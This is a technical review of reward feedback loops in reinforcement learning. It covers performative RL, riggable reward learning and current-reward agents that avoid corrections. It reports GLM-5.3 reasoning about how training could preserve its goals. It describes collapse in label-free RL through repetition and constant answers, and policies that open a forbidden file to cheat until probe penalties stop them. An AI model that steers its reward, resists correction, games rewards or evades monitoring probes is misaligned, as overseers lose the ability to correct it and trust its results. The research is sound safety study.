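*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictions that change the data they are meant to predict, a problem related to what a policy would do if it fully accounted for its influence on the reward. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to policies that change their own rewards and environments, such as a recommender that changes how people use a platform.

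Let V(π, π′) be the return of policy π when the reward and environment are those that policy π′ produces. A policy π_S is performatively stable if no other policy does better under the conditions that π_S produces:

V(π_S, π_S) ≥ V(π, π_S) for every π

A policy π_P is performatively optimal if no other policy does better when each is judged under the conditions that it produces itself:

V(π_P, π_P) ≥ V(π, π) for every π

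Mandal and colleagues show the difference between a stable policy and an optimal one with a choice between two actions. If the policy takes action *a* with probability q, then *a* earns 0.5 − εq and *b* earns 0.5 + εq. Always taking *b* is stable and earns 0.5 per step. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy has q = 1/4 and earns 0.525 per step, because sometimes taking *a* raises the reward for *b*. But this policy isn't stable, because *b* now earns more than *a* and a policy retrained on these rewards would return to always taking *b*.

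#### A reward weight that responds to the policy

The same difference can be much larger with a learned reward. Let x be a policy setting, such as how formal a model's answers are, and let w be the weight that the reward gives to formality. The policy maximises

wx − x²/2

After each round of training, engineers refit the reward, and the weight becomes

w = 1 + 0.4x

For a fixed weight, the best setting is x = w. Starting from w = 1, repeated retraining produces settings of 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.62, and settles at 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The loop gain is 0.4, so the distance from this limit shrinks by 60% per round.

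A policy that counts its influence substitutes the formula for w into its objective:

(1 + 0.4x)x − x²/2 = x − 0.1x²

This is highest at x = 5, where the weight is 3.

| | Weight fixed at 1 | Repeated retraining | Policy that counts its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting x | 1 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Final weight w | 1 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Measured reward | 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.5 |
| Reward by the original weight of 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | −7.5 |

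Moving from the stable setting to x = 5 raises measured reward by 1.11. The behaviour part is −5.56, because the reward function at the stable point would score the new behaviour at −4.17, and the drift part is +6.67. Repeated retraining also lowers the reward computed with the original weight from 0.5 to 0.28, so a stable policy isn't necessarily a good one. If the original weight was wrong, some of this change may be an improvement, but the measured reward can't show that.

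The policy at x = 5 gives up immediate reward to keep the weight high. With the weight fixed at 3, it receives 2.5 at x = 5 but could receive 4.5 at x = 3. Engineers could test for this behavior by freezing the reward and continuing training. A policy at the stable point would stay where it is, while this one would move from x = 5 to x = 3.

The horizon determines how much influence the policy counts. If the weight responds one step after the policy acts, a policy with discount factor γ that plans optimally settles at

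x = 1/(0.6 − 0.4γ)

The result is 1.67 for γ = 0, 2.5 for γ = 0.5 and 4.9 for γ = 0.99.

#### Reaching each point

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the reward and environment respond smoothly to the policy and a penalty on uneven behaviour is strong enough. In the example, a stronger penalty lowers the loop gain. If λx²/2 replaces x²/2, the best setting for a fixed weight w is w/λ, so the loop gain is 0.4/λ and retraining converges for any λ above 0.4.

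The general condition is much stricter. With S states, it requires a penalty strength λ of more than

12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

where ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the reward and the environment's transitions respond to the policy. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and unchanging transitions, λ must exceed about 76,000. If rewards are at most 1, the return can't exceed 10, so such a penalty would mostly make the policy spread its visits as evenly as the environment allows. The condition is sufficient, though, and retraining may converge with much weaker penalties.

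*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a standard model of problems with very many states. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the same retraining procedure when some of the data are corrupted, again with the goal of finding an approximately stable policy.

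*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes this focus on stable policies because they can be suboptimal, and proposes a method that reaches the optimal policy. This aim makes sense if the reward still measures what the designers want after the policy has changed it. If a learned reward only approximates their goal, the performatively optimal policy may be the one that steers the reward most. In the formality example, the method would aim for x = 5.

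### Reward learning that the policy can't push

Designers can try to make it useless or impossible for a policy to influence its reward, instead of limiting what the algorithm credits. Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions for this. They describe reward learning as a process that assigns probabilities to possible reward functions after a complete history of actions and observations.

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected reward function is the same whatever the policy does next. The formality example is riggable because the expected weight, 1 + 0.4x, depends on x.

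A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the probabilities of the reward functions, and the policy's observations only provide evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

The child who asks a parent about a career illustrates both conditions. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent instead answers "banker" or "doctor" independently and with equal probability, the process is unriggable, because the expected chance of each answer is the same whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask determines the career.

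A chess example shows how much harm an unriggable process can allow. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns the reward for losing. Either way, the probability of being rewarded for a white win is 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent should reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

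Riggable processes can also make an agent accept a loss under every possible reward function. Suppose the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either career's reward function. The child still asks her, because a banker can then get 10 − 1 = 9, while a doctor can get only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never accepts such a loss if the process is unriggable. They also prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes an optimal policy accept one.

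#### What the reward would have been

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent optimises the reward that the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to an instruction to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent would then gain nothing by replacing the message in the envelope.

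One test of the idea uses a small grid where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The default policy goes to the mother, so the correct reward is the one she would name.

| What the agent knows about the answers | Behaviour of the standard agent | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
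| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them because, without an answer, its reward remains an even mixture of the two careers, and half of the money's value is still more than the stethoscope's.

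Counterfactual learning requires a model that can predict what would have happened under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under that policy. They also discuss an agent that treats the intended reward as a hidden fact and uses human feedback as evidence about it. This approach depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to the intended reward. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss valid corrections. Such agents can also have an incentive to get more information by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

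### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that judge future outcomes by the reward function they have now. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ holds the reward function's parameters at that time. A current-reward agent replaces Θₜ with Θₖ in every term. It doesn't benefit directly from changing its reward function to one that gives higher rewards, because it doesn't use the later function to evaluate its plan.

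The later reward function can still matter because it will guide the agent's future actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that plan as if they would keep pursuing the current reward. In their example, the designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change it directly.

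An ordinary agent changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A current-reward agent that considers future changes avoids the user and collects rocks, because a correction would lead it to stop collecting them. A current-reward agent that ignores future changes neither seeks nor avoids the correction. It receives the correction when it passes the user on its way, and then collects diamonds.

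The formality example shows the same difference in numbers. Suppose the weight is 1 now and will be 1 + 0.4x in a second and final round. A current-reward agent that ignores the change chooses x = 1. An agent that considers it maximises

x − x²/2 + [½ − (0.4x)²/2]

where the bracket is the value of the second round's behaviour under the current weight. It chooses x = 0.86, giving up a little reward now to keep the weight from rising as far.

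These results assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it can't directly affect the environment, and that it scores only states of the environment, not the reward function itself. For agents that consider future changes, the reward function must also contain no information about how the environment will develop. A reward computed from the policy's own features fits these assumptions poorly, because changing the features can change both the reward and the policy's actions.

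| Condition | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unriggable learning | Pushing the expected reward function in a chosen direction | Limits how people can revise the reward, and still allows reversals like the one in chess |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Choosing which reward function the process will learn | Designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence, and the computation can be expensive |
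| Current reward, considering future changes | Seeking a more generous reward function | The agent may resist corrections |
| Current reward, ignoring future changes | Any incentive to cause or prevent a change | The agent can't prepare for changes, and its behaviour may be inconsistent over time |

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Both of their conditions are therefore hard to combine with regular retraining on new human feedback. An agent that ignores future changes leaves room for such feedback, but this doesn't stop accidental drift. In the formality example, such an agent chooses 1, then 1.4, then 1.56, just as under repeated retraining.

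It is also hard to know which kind of agent a training algorithm produces. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that off-policy methods such as Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to their reward. But Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning could exploit its influence on later rewards even with a discount factor of zero, so engineers would have to test how a particular learner behaves.

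### Policies that reason about their training

A language model might also consider its influence on training in its own reasoning, even if the algorithm doesn't credit that influence. Højmark and Newman (2026) report such reasoning in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In standard behavioural evaluations, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that training on its outputs could reinforce an action and make similar actions more likely in future models. The evaluators hadn't tried to elicit this, and the environments didn't mention training. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning.

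Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from the model's efforts to work out what reinforcement learning would reward. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought matched its developers' intentions. They warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve goals its developers didn't want.

The report is evidence that a model can reason about its future training, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 changed a reward function or gained reward by doing so. The reasoning was mostly about which behaviour an update would reinforce, which is possible even when the reward function is frozen. To show steering, researchers would have to demonstrate that the model's actions changed how a later reader scored the same behaviour, and that this change increased the model's reward.

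## Why does training on a model's own confidence or votes collapse?

Engineers can train a language model without human labels, an answer checker or a separate reward model by rewarding it for being confident or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. Both rewards depend on the model's current output probabilities, so every update to the model also changes the reward. Accuracy usually improves at first, sometimes as fast as with rewards for correct answers. If training continues, the reward often keeps rising while accuracy falls to near zero.

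### Three rewards that need no labels

Let pᵢ be the model's probability distribution over the next token at position i of an answer y, and |y| the number of tokens. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several label-free rewards, including these:

Low entropy: r = −(1/|y|) Σ H(pᵢ)

Self-certainty: r = (1/|y|) Σ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

Majority vote: r = 1 if y gives the most common final answer among N samples, and 0 otherwise

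H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when many tokens are plausible. KL(U ‖ p) measures how far p is from U, the distribution that gives every token the same probability. With two possible tokens, a shift from 50–50 to 90–10 raises the entropy reward, −H, from −0.69 to −0.33 and self-certainty from 0 to 0.51. The entropy reward can't exceed zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit.

These rewards can help because confident or frequent answers are more often right. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), Qwen3-4B made eight attempts at each of 29,434 problems. At least half of the attempts agreed on an answer for 91% of the problems, and that answer was right 87% of the time. On the 9,218 problems where no more than six attempts agreed, these figures fell to 72% and 69%. Votes are therefore least reliable on the problems that contribute most to training, since a unanimous group has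 zero advantage under GRPO.

A model can also maximize each of these rewards without answering correctly. If the reward is for low average entropy, the model can raise it by repeating text, because it can predict repeated text almost perfectly. For example, if a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to about 0.06. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favors short answers, because this probability is the product of the token probabilities. At 0.9 per token, it is 0.35 for 10 tokens and 0.00003 for 100. He and colleagues observed repetition under entropy rewards and very short answers under the probability reward.

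A model trained on majority votes can maximize its reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models on a fraction problem whose answer is 142. The model trained on entropy repeated a phrase about simplifying the next fraction until it reached the length limit. The model trained on votes worked out 142 correctly, then gave 0 as its final answer.

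### A voting loop with two answers

When a model votes with 15 samples on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right about 21% of the time if each sample is right 40% of the time, and about 79% of the time if each is right 60% of the time. Training reinforces whichever answer wins, so it usually makes a model that starts at 40% worse and one that starts at 60% better.

Chance in the early votes can strongly affect later ones. Suppose each update doubles the odds of the winning answer. If a model with 40% accuracy gets one vote wrong, its accuracy falls to 25%, and its next vote has less than a 2% chance of being right. If it gets that first vote right, its accuracy rises to 57%, and its next vote has a 71% chance of being right.

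Near 50%, each extra percentage point of model accuracy adds about 3.1 points to the accuracy of the vote. If training then brought the model's accuracy to match the vote's, the loop gain would be 3.1. An accuracy of 50% is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and the stable ones are 0% and 100%.

Taking more samples makes the vote more consistent but doesn't correct a wrong majority. With 101 samples, the vote of the model that is right 40% of the time is correct only about 2% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, while the error from a wrong underlying majority remains. It adds that detecting a wrong majority generally requires outside information.

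With more than two answers, the correct one only has to be the most common. *Label-free steering* (2026) bounds the chance that the vote fails by

(K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2)

where K is the number of possible answers, G is the number of samples, and Δ is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, the bound for 100 samples is about 7%. A model that is right 40% of the time can therefore learn from its votes if its errors are scattered.

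He and colleagues also calculate the effect of the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the penalty has strength β, training to completion on one vote multiplies the winning answer's odds by e^(1/β). Each time engineers make the new policy the reference, the next round multiplies the odds again, so the model becomes certain of its initial majority answer as long as that answer keeps winning. If the reference is frozen, the odds are multiplied only once. With β = 0.5, an answer with a probability of 60% would rise to 92% and stay there. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use coefficients of 0.001 to 0.005, which are too small to prevent near-certainty even with a frozen reference.

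### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The two-answer example treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the rest comes from other questions in the batch. When the majority answer to a question was wrong, an update based on votes still made correct answers more likely in 82% of cases.

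Wrong votes did little harm because their errors pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. On five models, the expected update from votes had almost exactly the same direction as the update from correct answers. To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted about 20% of the correct rewards. Random corruption left the update's direction unchanged. When they instead used response length to choose which rewards to corrupt, the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction), and it became negative when they corrupted 31% of the rewards this way.

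This helps explain why training can improve a model and then ruin it. Scattered mistakes cancel out, but training keeps reinforcing a habit that earns reward on every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, when trained with majority voting, ended up answering "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions for which "1" was correct.

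Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only about 20 steps, too few to show whether the errors would eventually align. Over the nine steps they checked, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than independent errors would. On the MATH-500 benchmark, training with vote rewards raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

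### How long the gains last

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five label-free rewards, after tuning the settings for each. Voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. A longer run with the most stable settings they found still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

How quickly training collapses depends heavily on the starting model. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps before fewer than 1% of their vote-based rewards matched the correct ones. Models that lasted longer also gained more from later training on correct answers. This suggests that the time to collapse partly measures how well a model's confidence tracks correctness before training.

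Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. Even training on 32 questions chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong improved scores on other problems. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 questions had moved about half as far from its initial output distribution as the one trained on 512.

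However, training directly on a small test set isn't always safe. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained five models this way on six benchmarks, and scored the final checkpoint so that a late collapse would count. Training collapsed in 11 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations with entropy rewards and in 3 with plain voting. Voting also did damage without a complete collapse, for example reducing Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on one set of math questions from 39.5% to 10.9%.

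### A rephrased question and a slow teacher

*Co-rewarding* tests two ways to weaken the loop. In the rephrased-question variant, another model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question without changing its answer. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. Both labels still come from the current policy, so training can reinforce an error that appears in the answers to both versions.

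In the teacher variant, the labels come from a teacher model that is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy. At each step, the majority answer among eight teacher samples becomes the label, and the policy gets reward when its own samples match it. The weight α on the teacher's old parameters rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve, so the teacher follows the policy more and more slowly. If the teacher updates once per training step, the initial model still makes up about 22% of the average after 300 steps. The teacher is almost frozen during the last 75 steps, which contribute only about 4% of the average.

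Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the rephrased-question and teacher variants with rewards based on entropy, self-certainty, plain voting and correct answers, using GRPO throughout. Runs lasted 170–220 steps on the 7,500 questions of the MATH dataset and 300–330 steps on the roughly 14,100 questions of DAPO-14k. The validation curves for entropy, self-certainty and plain voting all rose and then collapsed. The rephrased-question variant was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, while the teacher variant was stable on both.

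The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks: MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME24.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B, MATH | Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.3% | 65.0% | 39.7% | 40.7% |
| Plain voting | 58.6% | 57.9% | 38.8% | 35.0% |
| Plain voting on original and rephrased questions | 59.8% | – | 40.0% | – |
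| Votes exchanged between the two versions | 60.3% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 36.1% |
| Frozen teacher | 58.5% | 58.5% | 39.3% | 36.9% |
| EMA teacher | 60.3% | 61.3% | 40.6% | 39.0% |
| EMA teacher and exchanged votes | 59.9% | 61.3% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

The averages combine very different results on individual benchmarks. After training on DAPO-14k with an EMA teacher, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of fairly easy word problems, compared with 87.2% after training on correct answers. But it scored lower with the EMA teacher on the harder benchmarks, with 80.6% against 86.6% on MATH500, 54.4% against 61.8% on AMC, and 16.4% against 24.6% on AIME24.

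The scores for plain voting were measured before it collapsed, so they understate how much stability helps when nobody stops a run in time. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, collapse reduced the MATH500 score from 73.4% to 2.8%. The model's score on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, hardly changed, which suggests that it had mainly learned to put a wrong answer in the final-answer box. Models trained on self-certainty also lost much of their coding ability, falling from 50.1% to 8.1% on CRUX.

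### What the second question and the delay each contribute

Much of the benefit of rephrasing comes from having more questions. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added the rephrased questions to plain voting on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 1.1 points, and exchanging labels added only another 0.5. For Llama, the gains were 1.2 and 0.9 points, respectively. On DAPO-14k, adding exchanged votes to an EMA teacher barely changed either model's average.

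A frozen teacher, whose labels can't follow the policy, did about as well on MATH as plain voting did before it collapsed, and somewhat better on DAPO-14k. Letting the teacher update raised the average score by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The updated teacher's labels also became more accurate during training, while the accuracy of the frozen teacher's labels stayed nearly flat. Delay therefore protects the labels from sudden changes in the policy, but most of the gain in scores comes from updating the teacher as the policy improves.

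Wilson and colleagues' results are also evidence against permanently freezing the model that supplies the labels. Labels from the initial model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy, but training on them produced far less of the useful update.

In plain voting, each response helps choose the label that determines its own reward, whereas the teacher's labels come from separate samples. The comparison lacks a control that takes separate samples from the current policy, without any delay, to show how much of the teacher's benefit comes from this separation.

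### Can a slow teacher prevent collapse?

A slow teacher can stop a brief mistake from reinforcing itself. Suppose the policy starts answering "1" to every question. With plain voting, "1" immediately becomes the label. With α at 0.99, 20 updates move the teacher's weights only about 18% of the way towards the policy's new weights. If the teacher's majority answers stay the same, the policy loses reward for answering "1", so the reward favours returning to its earlier answers. Voting helps because small changes in the teacher don't affect the label unless they change which answer wins.

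A persistent error still reaches the teacher. If the teacher is right 40% of the time on the earlier question with two answers, most of its majority votes are wrong, and training on them might reduce the policy's accuracy to 5%. If log-odds change in proportion to the weights, 100 updates at α = 0.99 then lower the teacher's accuracy to about 12%, and its majority votes are almost never right. At α = 0.9999, the same change takes about 10,000 updates. As with other lagged copies, the delay slows the decline but does not reverse it.

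If the policy stops changing, the teacher eventually converges to it. They then give the same answers, right or wrong, so the reward cannot correct an error they share.

The experiments in *Co-rewarding* are too short to show that the teacher prevents collapse. The longest runs made about three passes through the data, while He and colleagues' most stable voting run made about four before it collapsed. The schedule for α also nearly freezes the teacher by the end. A stronger test would hold α constant, train for many more steps, and include questions that the teacher initially gets wrong.

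### Averaging over possible votes

A response's reward in plain voting also depends on which other samples happen to be in its group. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce this randomness in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*. They sample 16 responses for training and 16 extra ones, then form up to 10,000 groups around each training response. They calculate the response's expected advantage from the share of these groups in which it would earn reward.

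Averaging makes the reward less noisy and gives rare correct answers some credit, but it doesn't correct a wrong majority, so wrong answers still earn more. In the two-answer example with 15 samples and 40% accuracy, a correct response matches the majority if at least 7 of the other 14 are also correct, which happens about 31% of the time. A wrong response matches the majority about 85% of the time.

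Wang, Liu and colleagues trained four models for one pass through DAPO-14k. The one run whose length they report took 211 steps. Several existing methods improved and then collapsed, while the group-averaged versions kept improving or levelled off. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding.

| Model | Plain voting | Co-rewarding | Best group-averaged version | Correct answers |
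|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 18.4% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.0% | 27.1% | 30.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.5% | 34.9% | 38.0% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.5% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

In this independent test, Co-rewarding was at most 0.7 points better than plain voting. One likely reason is that Wang, Liu and colleagues checked each run every 20 steps on 500 labelled problems and kept the best checkpoint. A method that collapses late is then judged by a checkpoint from before the collapse, which hides much of the advantage of a stable method. Choosing the checkpoint this way also required labels, although the training itself did not.

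### Adding information from outside the loop

Some remedies limit what the reward can reinforce. *Don't Peek at the Answer* blocks the gradient from the tokens that state the final answer, so votes can reinforce only the reasoning. This reduced the drift towards answering "1".

Another option is to use a task where checking is easier than solving. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value, and had the models check their own solutions. The reward became less accurate around step 200 as the policies exploited the checker, but it then recovered, and the policies kept improving. The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

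A limited number of well-chosen correct labels can also help. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong vote-based labels as the main cause of collapse and compares ways to choose which ones to correct. Correcting the labels whose replacement would change the advantages most worked best. Training still collapsed with the other methods.

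## What happens when the reward is read from the policy's own activations?

Unlike a model's votes and confidence, a probe brings in information from outside the model, because engineers fit it to labelled examples, such as answers that a stronger model has checked for errors. But the probe may stop measuring what the labels described once the policy's features have drifted.

### How a probe becomes a reward

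A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of features, z, for every token. A linear probe turns the features at one layer into a score:

s = v · z + b

Here v is a direction in the space of features and b is a constant. To find v for a concept such as harmfulness, engineers collect harmful and harmless texts. They can then train a classifier to separate the two sets, or subtract one set's average features from the other's (the difference of means).

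These methods can give quite different directions. Suppose harmful and safe texts differ by 1 on average in each of two features, but the second feature has twice the standard deviation within each group. The difference of means weights both features equally. The best linear classifier gives the second feature a quarter of the weight of the first, so the two directions are about 31 degrees apart.

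Engineers combine the token scores into one number for the whole answer, then add it to the task's reward, or subtract it if the concept is unwanted. Scoring the policy's own activations takes very little extra compute because the policy has already produced them. A frozen reader needs more because it has to process every answer again.

### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire introduced Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce hallucinations (false claims) in long factual answers. The policy starts as Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes locates factual claims and flags those that are probably false. In a separate context, the policy then decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections.

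Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels for all four probes, checking the claims with web searches. During reinforcement learning, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's text. Prasad and colleagues multiplied each probe score by the original model's ratings of how legible and relevant the text was. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini directly.

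The probes also selected better attempts than Gemma's written grades did. When Gemma graded 256 of its own attempts at each correction, the ones it rated highest succeeded nearly 15 percentage points less often than those the probes chose.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes much more than the effect of training on the policy:

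| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the false claims they address | 13 |
| Full system | 58 |

The full system also generated 32 attempts at each correction and used the reward probes to choose among them. When the system did not insert corrections into the answer, the reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when it used the monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. Training on the feature reward therefore helped, but much of the 58% came from using probes while the model was answering.

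The trained policy made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't reduce errors by saying less. But Gemini supplied the labels for both the probes and the evaluation, so a consistent error in its judgements could affect both. Prasad and colleagues also audited a sample by hand.

The reward for a fixed correction couldn't drift during training because the probes read a frozen model's activations. To test whether the policy's own features had drifted, Prasad and colleagues ran the same probes on the trained policy's activations and again used them to choose among 32 corrections. The success rate was essentially the same. However, the test used only one seed, and it couldn't detect drift that raised or lowered all the scores in a group equally. Prasad and colleagues add that the policy might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

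### Attached, detached and frozen scores

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, compared different readers on a number puzzle called Countdown. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It received only an interval containing the target, along with instructions not to open a file that held the exact number. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, whether or not the policy had opened the file. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, so the policy could also learn to earn full reward without opening the file.

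A probe at layer 19 detected use of the forbidden file. Fel and colleagues took the highest probe score in each attempt, standardised these scores within groups of 32, and subtracted up to 0.4 times the result from the reward. A score two standard deviations above the group's mean therefore lowered the reward by up to 0.8. Like GRPO's normalisation, standardising removes any drift that all the scores in a group share.

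The score came from the current policy with the gradient detached, the current policy with the gradient attached, or a frozen reader. The frozen reader was Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model with its own probe direction, so freezing was not the only difference between this version and the other two. Each version had three runs of 150 updates.

With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. All three versions of the probe penalty nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates and reached honest solve rates of 96–98%. Penalising a random direction had no such effect. Discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

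The versions differed much more in how well the original probe still worked. Fel and colleagues ran each checkpoint on the same texts from the untrained model, so any change in accuracy had to come from drift in the features. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Score used in training | Original probe after 150 updates | Newly fitted probe |
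|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| Attached | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Detached or frozen | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

The original probe became almost useless in the attached version, although the features still contained the information and the policy had stopped cheating. Attaching the score changes the features directly, as expected from the two-term gradient. The probe also got worse in the other versions, though by less, which shows that detaching the score doesn't stop the features from changing.

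Fel and colleagues then tested the trained policies on 512 chess puzzles in which a forbidden file contained the best move. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of puzzles honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% of episodes. Policies trained with a probe penalty opened it in at most 0.4%. Honest solve rates were 48–60% for policies that had used their own features and 71% for those trained with the frozen reader. The frozen reader was also larger, and its size may explain the higher rate just as well as the freezing does.

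### When the probe supplies the whole reward

In Countdown, the task reward still defined the goal. Fel and colleagues also trained models to avoid harmful answers using the internal score as the entire reward. Only a penalty for diverging from a teacher model constrained the policy. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct modified to refuse less. They ran each setting with one seed for 50 updates, each on 32 harmful prompts.

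The attached version followed earlier work by Libon and colleagues, in which the gradient flows through a probe refitted after every update. The other two versions used a detached difference of means. One refitted it on the current policy after every update, and the other took it from a frozen copy of the initial model.

The table compares the best checkpoint from each. To qualify, a checkpoint had to keep 95% of the model's general usefulness and answer at least 80% of one set of safe prompts. The harm and safe-prompt results come from other prompts not used in the selection. Harm is scored from 0 to 1. The last column gives the original probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one. Each cell lists Mistral first and Llama second.

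| Reward | Harm | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 / 0.72 | 91% / 89% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Live reader, attached probe | 0.21 / 0.30 | 91% / 86% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Live reader, detached difference of means | 0.01 / 0.02 | 72% / 73% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Frozen reader, difference of means | 0.01 / 0.03 | 67% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The detached rewards reduced harm far more, but the models also refused more safe requests. With the frozen reader, Mistral left a third of the unseen safe prompts unanswered, up from 9% before training. The attached probe could also reduce harm further, to 0.05–0.07 on the prompts used for selection, but by then the models answered only 36–52% of safe prompts.

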